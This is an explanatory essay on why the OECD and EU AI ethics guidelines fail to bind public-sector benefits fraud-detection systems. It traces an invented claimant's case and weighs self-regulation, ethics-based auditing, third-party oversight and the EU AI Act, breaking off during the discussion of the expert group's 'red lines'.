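# Why AI ethics guidelines struggle to constrain deployed decision systems, and what third-party oversight would add

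## What the guidelines say and how a benefits decision system works

AI ethics guidelines are principles that governments, companies, researchers and international bodies publish for building and using artificial intelligence. Ignoring them carries no legal penalty. *AI in the EU* (Larsson, 2021) cites a 2019 count of at least 84 sets, 88 per cent of which had appeared after 2016. They share much of their vocabulary (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, privacy), but the same count found that they differ on what the words mean and how to put them into practice.

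Public agencies now rely on decision systems, which are software that makes or shapes decisions about people, using either fixed rules or a model learned from data. Some systems that check benefit claims for errors and fraud have seriously harmed people who did nothing wrong, including in countries whose governments endorse AI ethics principles. Lawyers, computer scientists and campaigners disagree about why the principles did so little to prevent this, and whether inspection by outsiders would do more. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing something about what the principles say and how the software processes a claim.

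### Two sets of principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the first AI standard that governments agreed among themselves. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a body of 38 mostly rich countries that compares policies and drafts common standards. Its ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, after more than 50 experts had met four times to prepare for it. Forty-two countries signed up that month, including all 36 OECD members at the time, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025), and the OECD now counts 47 adherents.

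Five principles address everyone who builds or runs AI:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law (fairness and privacy come under this heading)
3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

Five further recommendations to governments cover matters such as research funding and retraining workers. The OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, partly with generative AI in mind. Under one 2024 change relevant to welfare systems, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

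All of this is soft law, meaning norms that states or organisations agree to but that no court enforces directly. An OECD Decision binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it, but the OECD describes a Recommendation as "not legally binding". A Recommendation expresses a political commitment, and each government is expected to do its best to follow it. An OECD committee reports to the Council within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that. In the first such report, the OECD (2024) assessed how far adherents had implemented the Recommendation and reached a favourable verdict. The procedure does not produce findings about any particular agency's software.

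The European text is six weeks older. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came from a High-Level Expert Group, 52 people whom the Commission had appointed and who worked independently of it. They started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its results). From these they derived seven requirements:

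1. human control, so that people can oversee the system and step in
2. reliability, even in the face of faults and attacks
3. privacy, along with sound management of data
4. transparency about how the system works
5. fair treatment of different groups, and access for all
6. benefit to society and the environment
7. accountability, including redress for people whom the system harms

The group says trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Larsson points out, however, that the Guidelines cover only ethics and robustness and disclaim any guidance on complying with the law, even though accountability, transparency and data protection are already largely legal matters. This omission matters more for a benefits agency than for the maker of a music app. A claimant's lawyer would probably begin by asking whether the agency had legal authority to combine tax and housing records or to demand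 money back, and the Guidelines don't address either question.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is a questionnaire meant to help organisations apply the seven requirements. The group tested an earlier version on volunteers in the second half of 2019. The list is a tool for self-regulation, in which an organisation or industry writes its own rules and checks its own compliance. Staff answer questions about their own system and may add or leave out elements. One question is whether independent third parties can audit the system, but an organisation that answers no faces no consequences. In a disclaimer, the group's members also decline to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

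### One sentence on fairness

Both texts have fairness provisions that ought to apply to benefit claims. The second OECD principle says that "AI actors", a term that covers those who operate a system as well as those who build it, should respect values including "non-discrimination and equality" and "fairness". The European Commission's summary of the Guidelines says that "Unfair bias must be avoided". Suppose a fraud-detection system sends investigators to 6 per cent of the single parents who claim a benefit and to 3 per cent of other claimants. Has the agency violated either provision?

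There is no way to tell, because neither sentence mentions single parents. The assessment list gives grounds of discrimination, including sex, race, disability, property and birth, but only as examples, so somebody still has to decide whether family status belongs there. The sentences also don't specify what to compare. It could be the share of each group that the system flags, or the share of honest people in each group that it flags, and *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) notes that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. Neither text gives a number for how large a gap is acceptable. Flagging single parents at twice the rate might be far too much, or it might be defensible if errors really are twice as common among them.

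The assessment list leaves the choice of fairness definition to the organisation, whose staff consider whether they looked at other definitions before choosing theirs and whether they consulted the communities affected. Pery, Rafiei and colleagues (2021) argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and Process Mining* that the minority groups who suffer from algorithmic bias are rarely included in defining fairness, so the definition tends to suit whoever already holds power. They do little to demonstrate this, but it could easily happen when an agency fills in its own questionnaire about its own claimants. If the agency decides that 6 against 3 is acceptable, or never checks, neither text provides for any consequence.

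Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because principles that cover hospital scanners, chatbots and welfare claims could hardly set one threshold for all of them. The failure to specify who checks compliance is harder to excuse, since a general text could require an independent examiner and let that examiner set the thresholds.

### A claim from application to appeal

A decision system has a provider, which builds it or puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it on people. A welfare agency that buys software is a deployer, and one that writes its own is both. Mökander and colleagues adopt a definition under which the system also includes the data it takes in and the whole setting of its use. Following one benefits claim from start to finish shows why that definition is sensible. The claimant, Ana, and the figures are invented, and real systems differ in the details.

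Ana works part-time and applies for a housing supplement of €200 a month for people on low incomes. She states on the form that she lives alone, which is true. Her brother, who has a full-time job, moved out at the end of February. The agency approves the claim and starts paying in March.

In October the agency's software uses Ana's national identity number to match her claim with records from the tax office and the population register. The register still lists her brother at her address because nobody updated it when he left. His wages would put the household over the income limit, so the software records a mismatch.

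The mismatch then goes into a model, along with other facts such as Ana's working hours and how often she has changed address. The provider trained this model on the files of past investigations. It produces a risk score, a number that ranks people by how likely they are to have some feature, in this case an error in the claim. Ana's score is 0.87. The score describes how often past files like hers contained an error, which depends on which claimants investigators chose to look into at the time, and it is not evidence about where her brother sleeps.

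The agency pays the supplement to 40,000 people but has staff to investigate only 800, so a manager sets the threshold for investigation to select the top 2 per cent of scores. This year, that means any score above 0.85. With a smaller team, the threshold would have been higher and the agency would not have contacted Ana.

A caseworker now opens her file. In principle the caseworker uses human judgement at this stage, but the agency's instructions can leave little room for it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes an example from the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County in the United States. Call workers there had access to hundreds of data elements about each family, more than they could use systematically, and the county gave them a tool that condensed the data into a single score. The workers still made the decisions, but specific guidelines strongly encouraged them to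 open an investigation in the highest-scoring cases.

Ana's caseworker opens an investigation and writes to her, asking her to prove within two weeks that she lives alone. It is not obvious what would count as proof, and the investigator finds her signed statement insufficient. Software then multiplies €200 by the eight months from March to October and produces a demand for €1,600. Ana appeals. An official inside the agency reviews the case first. She can then go to a tribunal, where her brother's new lease would probably settle the case.

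| Step | Who decides | What Ana can see |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Legislators set the conditions; the agency designs the form | The form and the conditions |
| Data matching | The agency chooses which registers to join | At most a general notice that the agency compares records |
| Score | The provider and the agency choose the training files and the inputs | Nothing |
| Threshold | A manager, according to staff numbers | Nothing |
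| Caseworker | The caseworker, under the agency's instructions | Nothing |
| Investigation | The investigator | A letter asking for proof |
| Repayment demand | Software calculates the sum; an official may or may not look at it | The sum and the period |
| Appeal | An official in the agency, then a tribunal | Her file, possibly without the score |

The third OECD principle, which is relevant to the right-hand column, calls for plain information about the data and logic behind a decision, but only "where feasible and useful". It also calls for information that would let people adversely affected challenge the result. An agency could cite the principle to argue that explaining the score would help fraudsters and is therefore not useful. Ana could cite the same principle to reply that she can't challenge a number she doesn't know exists.

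Removing the score and the threshold would not make the outcome any better for her. A single rule could calculate the overpayment and send the demand whenever the register shows two adults and the claim shows one. This rule involves no machine learning, and it would reach every claimant with a mismatch because it would not be limited by staff numbers. Australia's Robodebt scheme was a similarly simple system. It averaged people's yearly income across two-week periods and raised debts from the result, though many of them had earned unevenly through the year.

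Whether a rule like that falls under the guidelines depends on whose definition of AI applies. The High-Level Expert Group on AI counts software that uses "symbolic rules" as AI. The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and an agency could plausibly argue that a one-line rule infers nothing. Ana would get the same letter under either definition. A search for bugs would not have helped her either, because the software did what its designers had specified. Mökander and colleagues report that most serious errors in such systems come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. In her case, the flawed requirement was to treat an old register entry as a fact.

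### Who could check, and what would bind

If Ana wins her appeal, the agency cancels her debt, but the tribunal does not learn how many of the other 799 people under investigation also had an outdated register entry. Finding that out requires examining the whole system, which is the purpose of an audit.

In a first-party audit, an organisation checks its own system. In a second-party audit, a firm that the organisation hires or does business with checks it, and in a third-party audit, an independent body does. People disagree about how to classify audits by hired consultants. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) observes that some people call these audits "third party", although the payment may mean that they do not count as external oversight. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes audits by consultancies that work for the developer, including the big accounting firms, as second-party, and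 reserves "third-party" for audits by organisations with no contractual tie to the developer. This stricter definition seems better for welfare systems, because a firm hoping for next year's contract has a reason to go easy. It should also exclude firms paid by the agency that uses the system, because the agency may have as much to lose from a bad result as the company that built the software.

Journalists and academics have exposed weaknesses in AI systems without any formal role, but *Outsider Oversight* notes that such work does not conventionally count as auditing. Third-party oversight, in the fuller sense, means examination by an independent body that has access to the system itself, not only to the letters that claimants receive. Its findings must also be able to lead to consequences, so that the agency cannot simply ignore them.

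To bind Ana's agency, a norm would need a specific duty, someone able to detect a breach, and a consequence for it. "Respect fairness" is too vague a duty, but "send no repayment demand based on a register entry you have not verified" would be specific enough. Detecting breaches requires comparing demands with register entries across thousands of files, which no single claimant can do. A court might then cancel the debts, or a regulator might fine the agency or order it to switch the system off. Existing law can sometimes supply all of this. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a welfare fraud detection system, was unlawful because it did not comply with the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argues that the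 ruling's immediate effects were limited because the court confined itself to the circumstances of the case and settled little about automated fraud detection in general.

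## The case for guidelines and self-regulation

Neither the OECD principles nor the EU Guidelines could have bound Ana's agency, and defenders of guidelines can accept this. They make two claims, which people often confuse. The first is that guidelines shape later laws. The second is that guidelines constrain systems already in use, because organisations that adopt them build and run their software differently. Evidence that guidelines influence law does little to show that they influence software. A principle could appear word for word in a 2024 statute and still have had no effect on a repayment demand that an agency sent in 2020.

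Much of AI ethics borrows its principles from medical ethics. According to *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), this approach has worked especially well where ethics contributes to binding regulation. It has worked less well in daily practice, because developers find it hard to turn principles into specific actions.

### Speed, reach and revision

Governments can agree on a text much faster when it isn't legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the EU have signed it, but it was still not binding on any of them in March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The OECD's experts needed only four meetings to draft its AI principles, and the G20 based its own principles on them in the same year. That extended the principles to China and Russia,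 which are not OECD members.

In many countries, the realistic alternative to soft law on AI is no AI rule at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half of the jurisdictions it studied had no binding AI instrument of their own. In Japan, Kenya and Chile, among others, the strongest instrument available was guidance, a code of practice or a bill that had not passed. When Canada's AI bill stalled, the government seemed to fall back on a voluntary code, an impact assessment tool and a strategy for the civil service, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). This lack of binding rules is a good argument for guidelines on general-purpose models, which the twenty-country study covers. It is a weaker argument for guidelines on benefit claims, because social security law, data protection law and the right of appeal apply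 to Ana's claim whether or not her country has an AI statute.

Soft law is also easier to revise than statutes. In 2020 the US Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system into a statute, almost unchanged. The OECD updated its own text in 2023, after ChatGPT made it obvious that the definition left out generated content, but the statute kept the old wording. In a set of commentaries by Custis, Walker and colleagues, Walker argues that Congress must now replace it. However, statutes can be written so that they need less revision. Garcia and Tursman, in a 2026 handbook on legal definitions from the policy group Aspen Digital, describe a 2019 US bill that covered software according to the decisions it affects. That definition needed no update when generative AI arrived. A rule against demanding money based on an unverified register entry would probably not need one either, so adaptability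 seems a poor reason to prefer guidelines for welfare systems.

The argument that developers know their systems best is harder to dismiss. The people who built Ana's risk model know which inputs they tried and where it performed badly, which a regulator starting from nothing would not know. Drafting principles with industry is one way to draw on that knowledge, but firms can also withhold it. Mökander and colleagues warn that other industries have used their informational advantage to obtain weaker standards.

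### From soft law to the AI Act

*Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce*, a 2025 paper, describes soft-law instruments as "proto-statutes". They accustom people to obligations before those obligations become binding, and they give lawyers, auditors and engineers time to learn the work of enforcement. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows a fairly direct test of this idea because the origins of some of its wording can be traced.

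The OECD began work on its definition in 2018. It chose to define an "AI system" instead of "AI" because it considered a system more tangible and more useful to policymakers. The 2019 text described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the same phrase. In November 2023 the OECD replaced it with "explicit or implicit objectives" and added that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Article 3(1) of the final Act contains both new phrases. Its wording is closer to the 2023 revision than to the 2019 version, to which Custis and colleagues trace it.

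Laws that adopted the definition's wording also took on its weaknesses. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that definitions across many regulatory texts have converged on a few sources, including OECD documents and a standard textbook, and that this has spread ambiguities as well as harmonising the law. For example, an agency that runs a one-line rule can now argue that the rule does not "infer" anything, and so falls outside a statute as well as a set of principles. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the Commission's guidance on the definition mentions expert-defined rules as one way for an AI system to produce its outputs, which would give a claimant's lawyer some reply.

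The seven requirements took a less direct route. The Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose without imposing duties. Under *Recital 7*, in the European Commission's online edition, the rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 Guidelines into account. The EU AI Act's *Recital 27* then lists all seven requirements and calls them non-binding. Most of them have a counterpart among the articles:

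| Requirement in the 2019 Guidelines | Where it reappears in the Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, on human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, on data governance |
| Transparency | Article 13, on information for deployers |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly in Article 10, which includes checking data for bias |
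| Societal and environmental well-being | Mainly Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Several articles, including Article 12 on logs and Article 17 on quality management |

Articles 10 to 17 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The shared wording of the definition is strong evidence of the OECD's influence. The table is weaker evidence, because European data protection law already required transparency and accountability, so lawmakers might have arrived at a similar list without any guidelines. Still, the lawmakers acknowledge the guidelines' influence in the recitals, and even a sceptical study, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), grants that self-regulatory principles can inspire legislation.

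None of this shows that the Guidelines constrained any system in use. More than five years passed between their publication and the Act's entry into force in August 2024, during which an agency could ignore them without penalty. Guidelines also don't reliably lead to law. Smuha's *Introductory Note* to the Act observes that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules.

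### Tools for putting principles into practice

To show that guidelines can constrain working systems, their defenders need a route from the document to the software. One such route is an impact assessment, in which an organisation works out a system's likely effects on people. Mökander and colleagues describe a procedure with eight steps:

1. describe the system's purpose
2. choose standards that someone can verify
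3. disclose the process, including the data and the parties involved
4. assess the effects on individuals and communities
5. decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risks
6. determine how reliable, safe and transparent the system is
7. document the results
8. review them periodically

At Ana's agency, the third step would have required someone to record that addresses come from the population register. The fourth would have been the time to ask what happens to claimants whose entries are out of date.

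Model documentation is a more modest measure. A model card briefly describes a model's properties and limitations, and a datasheet does the same for a dataset. A card for the agency's model could have recorded that the model was trained only on files from claimants whom earlier investigators had picked out. A caseworker who knew this would have had reason to put less weight on a score of 0.87.

Other tools explain individual scores. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the gap between one person's score and the average score among the inputs. To use invented figures, if the average were 0.30, Ana's score would be 0.57 above it, and SHAP might attribute 0.35 of that to the register mismatch, 0.12 to her working hours and 0.10 to her changes of address. She would then know what to contest. But she would not learn whether changes of address were a proxy for something else, such as being a single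 parent. Mökander and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind can miss such proxies.

Ethics boards review products and policies, and staff can bring them difficult cases. Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leadership, and a separate office sets internal rules. Boards sometimes reach conclusions that are awkward for the company, as when the ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, recognised that facial recognition needed public oversight. However, a board usually advises managers who are free to disregard it. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, writing in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), points out that IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not because of its internal ethics process.

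### Ethics-based auditing

Ethics-based auditing is the most developed of these proposals. Mökander and colleagues define it as a structured process in which an auditor assesses whether the present or past behaviour of an entity (a person, a department or a piece of software) is consistent with relevant principles or norms. They distinguish three kinds of audit and recommend combining them, and Ana's case shows why. A code audit, which reviews the source code, would have found no bug. In a functionality audit, which examines the rationale for decisions, the auditor could have questioned why a register mismatch counted against a claimant. An impact audit, which examines the effects of the system's outputs, could have shown how many of the 800 investigations arose from outdated entries.

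In ethics-based auditing, the auditor may be a government body, a contractor, an industry association or a special unit inside the organisation, as long as it works outside the normal chain of command. Because the audit can be first-, second- or third-party, it guarantees much less independence than third-party oversight. Managers remain responsible for the system, while the auditor verifies their claims about it and makes sure the records are good enough to answer questions from authorities or from people like Ana.

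Mökander and colleagues call this kind of governance "soft yet formal". It concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law, so the audit would not cover whether the agency had legal authority to match the registers. The organisation may also choose which principles to apply, provided they are coherent and justifiable. An agency with a lenient definition of fairness could therefore pass, but it would have to publish and defend that definition, so journalists and members of parliament could at least challenge it.

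In a companion article, Mökander and colleagues identify eleven points at which an audit can influence a system. These begin with the organisation's statement of values and run through staff training, consultation, product design and deployment to the monitoring of outputs. They also include incentives, which may matter more than the code in a benefits agency. If the agency promotes managers by how much money they recover, an auditor should report that this conflicts with its stated commitment to fairness. Monitoring could include an alert when, for example, more than a tenth of repayment demands fail on appeal.

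Mökander and Floridi (2021) advocate ethics-based auditing, but in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* they list sixteen constraints on it. Some are conceptual, such as the lack of agreement on what fairness means. Others are technical. For example, a system may behave differently in tests than in use. Organisations can also cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that altered its cars' exhaust emissions during tests. Auditors may also lack the information they need. Without data on ethnicity or disability, for instance, they cannot tell whether a system discriminates on those grounds.

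Mökander and colleagues concede that ethics-based auditing is infeasible unless regulators strongly compel it or the system's owner cooperates. Mökander and Floridi want governments to keep the power to impose sanctions and to authorise independent agencies to carry out the audits. The best-developed voluntary tool can therefore constrain organisations that want to be constrained, but its designers turn to the state to constrain the others.

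Two of their recommendations would give voluntary commitments some force without requiring everyone to adopt them. Regulators could fine organisations that publish misleading information about their systems, much as food law lets producers use meat but forbids them to label the result vegetarian. Governments could also audit their own systems and write ethical criteria into procurement. Procurement criteria look especially useful for welfare software because the agency could hold the provider to any principle written into the contract, though Ana would still depend on the agency to do so.

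### The charge of ethics washing

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) describes ethics washing as the use of ethical language to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require substantive concessions. The history of the EU Guidelines gives some support to the charge that ethics guidelines serve this purpose. Bietti cites an account by the researchers Taylor and Dencik in which, after months of discussion about "red lines" for AI, corporate members of the expert group insisted that the document not use the term. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act still banned some uses outright, so the Guidelines did not keep lawmakers from going further.

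One defence of guidelines is that public commitments make hypocrisy easier to expose. Mökander and colleagues argue that an organisation that states its principles publicly will find it harder to choose new ones to suit each decision, and that an audit can test its claims if the auditor is independent and the results are published. This is plausible, but it works only when both conditions are met. A company could also pass every audit and still engage in what Mökander and colleagues call ethics lobbying, which means using self-governance to delay or avoid necessary legislation.

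In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) argues that many critics have gone from condemning corporate ethics to dismissing ethics altogether, which she calls ethics bashing. They treat ethics as an inferior alternative to law or justice, or as nothing more than self-interested politics. Bietti thinks this misunderstands law, because people make moral commitments when they write and interpret laws. The critics are also making a moral argument when they call a company's ethics programme a sham.

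On this view, moral reasoning is useful in practice because different accounts of what is wrong with a technology call for different remedies. Bietti's example is surveillance. Someone who objects to the harm it causes might accept safeguards that reduce the harm, while someone who thinks it denies people respect might want a ban. The same applies to scoring benefit claimants. A more accurate model would help if the problem is false accusations, but not if the problem is that poor people are treated as suspects.

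Bietti accepts that self-regulation is sometimes welcome, for example where a public agency could not intervene effectively, but she concludes that most corporate ethics work is a façade. She argues that such work does little for society while the company controls its scope and funding, and that it can make objectionable practices look acceptable. In her view, taking morality seriously requires effective laws and robust external checks, especially where systems affect vulnerable people. Her argument supports using ethical reasoning to decide what the law should require, but it gives no reason to think that a company's or an agency's own principles will restrain the software it already runs.

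## The case that principles cannot bind without law

Critics of ethics guidelines generally accept the principles but object that organisations are free to ignore them. As O'Hara (2026) writes in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, "There is no legal demand to be ethical". That is less true for a benefits agency than for a private company, which affects how well the critics' arguments apply to Ana's case.

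### The comparison with medicine

Many AI principles are modeled on those of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. This resemblance gave the AI principles some credibility. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the resemblance is misleading because four other things help the principles work in medicine, and AI development largely lacks them.

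One is a common aim. Doctors and patients broadly want the patient to get well, and the law gives doctors a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests ahead of their own. Nobody owes Ana a duty like that. The company that built the risk model answers to its shareholders, and its customer is the agency. If the agency wants a tool that finds overpayments, the company benefits when its model flags a lot of payments, including some that were correct. Mittelstadt concludes that without a common aim, ethical decisions become a competition between interests.

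Medicine also has a long professional history, much of it shameful. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. This history has given doctors a fairly detailed idea of what misconduct looks like. AI developers come from many fields, and the codes of their main professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical. Developers may also never find out how their choices affected people. The engineer who made register mismatches an input to the model will not meet Ana. Mittelstadt cites research linking distance from potential victims to unethical behaviour at work.

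Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into routine, such as ethics committees, written policies and precedents from earlier cases, so a doctor on a ward seldom consults the principles directly. AI developers have methods too, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities. They tend to cover whom a team should consult and which values it should discuss, but not how to build those values into the software.

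Even with a good method, people who agree on a principle may still disagree on the rules they derive from it. Suppose everyone at Ana's agency agrees that the system should be fair. One official proposes that the share of single parents it flags should stay within one percentage point of the share for other claimants. Another proposes to achieve this by removing changes of address from the model. Each proposal needs its own defence, and a neighbouring agency could start from the same principle and reject both.

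Finally, medicine has ways to hold people accountable. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. Most countries don't require software engineers to have a licence, so an engineer whom the ACM expels can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work unless organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

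### Public agencies are not start-ups

All this fits a private developer better than a benefits office. Mittelstadt concedes that for software in the public sector, a commitment to the public interest "may be implicit in institutional or political structures", but does not pursue the point. In a country with a working system of administrative law, the commitment is explicit. The agency must pay people what the law entitles them to, use only the powers legislation gives it, and defend its decisions before a tribunal. Welfare administration also has a professional history of sorts, including decades of rulings on questions such as when two people count as living together.

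These duties fill some of the gaps that Mittelstadt describes, but they leave Ana worse off than a patient in two respects. First, the agency has to protect public money as well as claimants, so no official there is obliged to put her interests first. Second, an agency that buys its software may not understand how the model arrived at 0.87, even though it owes Ana a lawful decision. The provider understands the model but owes her very little directly. Mittelstadt's comparison therefore fits the provider well but the agency only in part.

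It is also unclear how much the principles contribute in medicine. If they succeed there because malpractice law and licensing boards back them, the law might account for nearly all of that success. Mittelstadt doesn't separate the effects of principles and law, and he admits that the approach has not been an unqualified success even in medicine. His conclusion that principles *alone* are not enough holds however much they contribute.

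Mittelstadt's choice of remedy is more doubtful. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with public-sector systems. Licensing would have done little for Ana, because her trouble came from the agency's decision to trust an old register entry, not from an incompetent engineer. His other suggestion, that AI ethics should deal with organisations and their business models as well as individual developers, suits her case better.

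Mittelstadt accepts that the principles could count as a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The EU AI Act grew partly out of the guidelines, but it doesn't require anyone to put a claimant's interests first, so by this standard it is at best a partial success.

### Agreeing on a word

Philosophers call "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts because people with different political beliefs can sincerely and rationally give them different meanings. A finance ministry might think a fair benefits system must find every wrong payment, while a claimants' association might think it must never take rent money from an honest person. Both could endorse the OECD principles without reservation and discover their disagreement only when somebody had to set the threshold for an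 investigation. Mittelstadt therefore warns against treating a compromise on wording as agreement about what to do.

Because AI ethics principles are vague and so many sets of them exist, an organisation can also look for the set that justifies what it already does. Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in calling this ethics shopping.

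Vagueness alone does not explain why guidelines fail to bind, because the law is full of vague words too. Statutes refer to "reasonable" care and "proportionate" measures, and the Dutch court that ruled against SyRI had to apply a right to privacy that contains no numbers. But when the parties to a lawsuit disagree about what privacy requires, a judge has to decide, and the government has to comply. Nobody has that job when the finance ministry and the claimants' association disagree about what the OECD meant by "fairness". More precise guidelines would help a bit, but an authority entitled to interpret them would probably help more.

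Molavi Vasse'i adds that human rights law has a structured way of handling conflicts between rights, or between a right and a collective interest. Most ethics codes give no guidance for when their principles conflict. This is a serious omission for a system that trades claimants' privacy against the recovery of public money.

### Who bears the cost

As Mittelstadt says, "Ethics has a cost." Consulting the people a system affects and settling arguments about what fairness means both take time. He expects companies to drop this work when it conflicts with commercial incentives. A benefits agency could face similar pressure, not from profits but from its budget and, quite possibly, a target for recovering money.

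Suppose, using invented figures, that Ana's agency sends out 500 repayment demands a year, each for €1,600, and that 100 of them are wrong. Checking every register entry by telephone beforehand would cost €40 per case, or €20,000 in total, and would spare claimants €160,000 in false debts, eight times the cost of the check. But if none of those 100 people would have appealed, the agency pays for the check and also gives up €160,000 that it would otherwise have collected. An official who proposes the check for the sake of fairness is therefore proposing to make the agency's results €180,000 worse.

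Bad publicity can change this calculation, but Mittelstadt points out that it works only while public attention lasts. People suspected of benefit fraud are unlikely to attract sympathetic attention or hold it for long. He also doubts that society can rely on employees' consciences, because those who put the public interest before their employer's often face serious personal consequences.

The incentive argument seems to be the critics' strongest for welfare systems, since it applies even to an agency that means well and fully understands its principles. But it supports some laws more than others. Fining a public agency mostly moves money from one public budget to another, and the managers responsible may hardly notice. Requiring the agency to prove a debt before collecting it would probably work better, because unverified demands would then bring in no money.

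### Ethics as a substitute for law

Some critics go further and argue that guidelines hold back binding laws, a charge known as ethics washing. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher on the EU expert group, used it when he called for binding, enforceable rules in a presentation to the European Parliament. The charge depends on intent, which is hard to prove, but several related claims don't.

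Hagendorff (2019) argues in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that when companies publish principles, they suggest to lawmakers that science and industry can govern themselves and that specific laws are unnecessary. This could happen even if everyone who wrote the principles was sincere. Hagendorff compared 21 major guidelines and found that privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. He notes that engineers can offer technical fixes for these topics, and that almost no guideline discussed AI in contexts such as care, help or welfare. A legislator reading the guidelines could easily get the impression that the remaining problems were for engineers to solve.

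Wagner worries that guidelines can demote rights people already have. In 2018 the European Commission announced that it would base its ethics guidelines on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is binding law. Wagner asks why it didn't call for enforcing those rights in digital technology instead. He calls the rights in such guidelines "potential fundamental rights", because nobody can claim them in court, and the Commission would probably make them binding only after frequent and well-publicised violations. He also describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

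The expert group's Guidelines partly address this by stating that all existing legal rights and obligations remain mandatory, and a footnote explains that fundamental rights are both binding law and moral entitlements. Molavi Vasse'i still finds it confusing and harmful to present the same requirement as both a binding norm and a non-binding principle, because companies might conclude that the law has become weaker. They would be wrong, since guidelines can't repeal the Charter. The danger is greater for someone like Ana, who might read an agency's ethics page and never learn that she has enforceable rights.

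Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020), in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, argue that the substitution is bad for ethics too. They say ethics has powerful teeth, but the field barely uses them because it is stuck in an approach based on principles, which industry can easily manipulate. Segerdahl, summarising their article on the Ethics Blog, says they object to a "law conception of ethics", in which ethics imitates legislation. They want ethics to help people notice what is new in a situation. At Ana's agency, this might mean asking how living under a score they cannot see affects people, a question that was on no checklist when the agency designed the system.

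*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) makes the most sweeping claim, that work on principles does harm by taking money and expertise from more effective work. This assumes a fixed supply of both, and Munn does not show that the people who drafted principles would otherwise have inspected systems or written laws. Some alternatives he recommends, such as model cards and datasheets, are also tools that defenders of guidelines use to put principles into practice. He is more convincing about particular institutions. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects against its principles, but gave it no power to veto or halt them.

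### The red lines

Critics can cite the EU expert group's dispute over "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Bergmann held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are.

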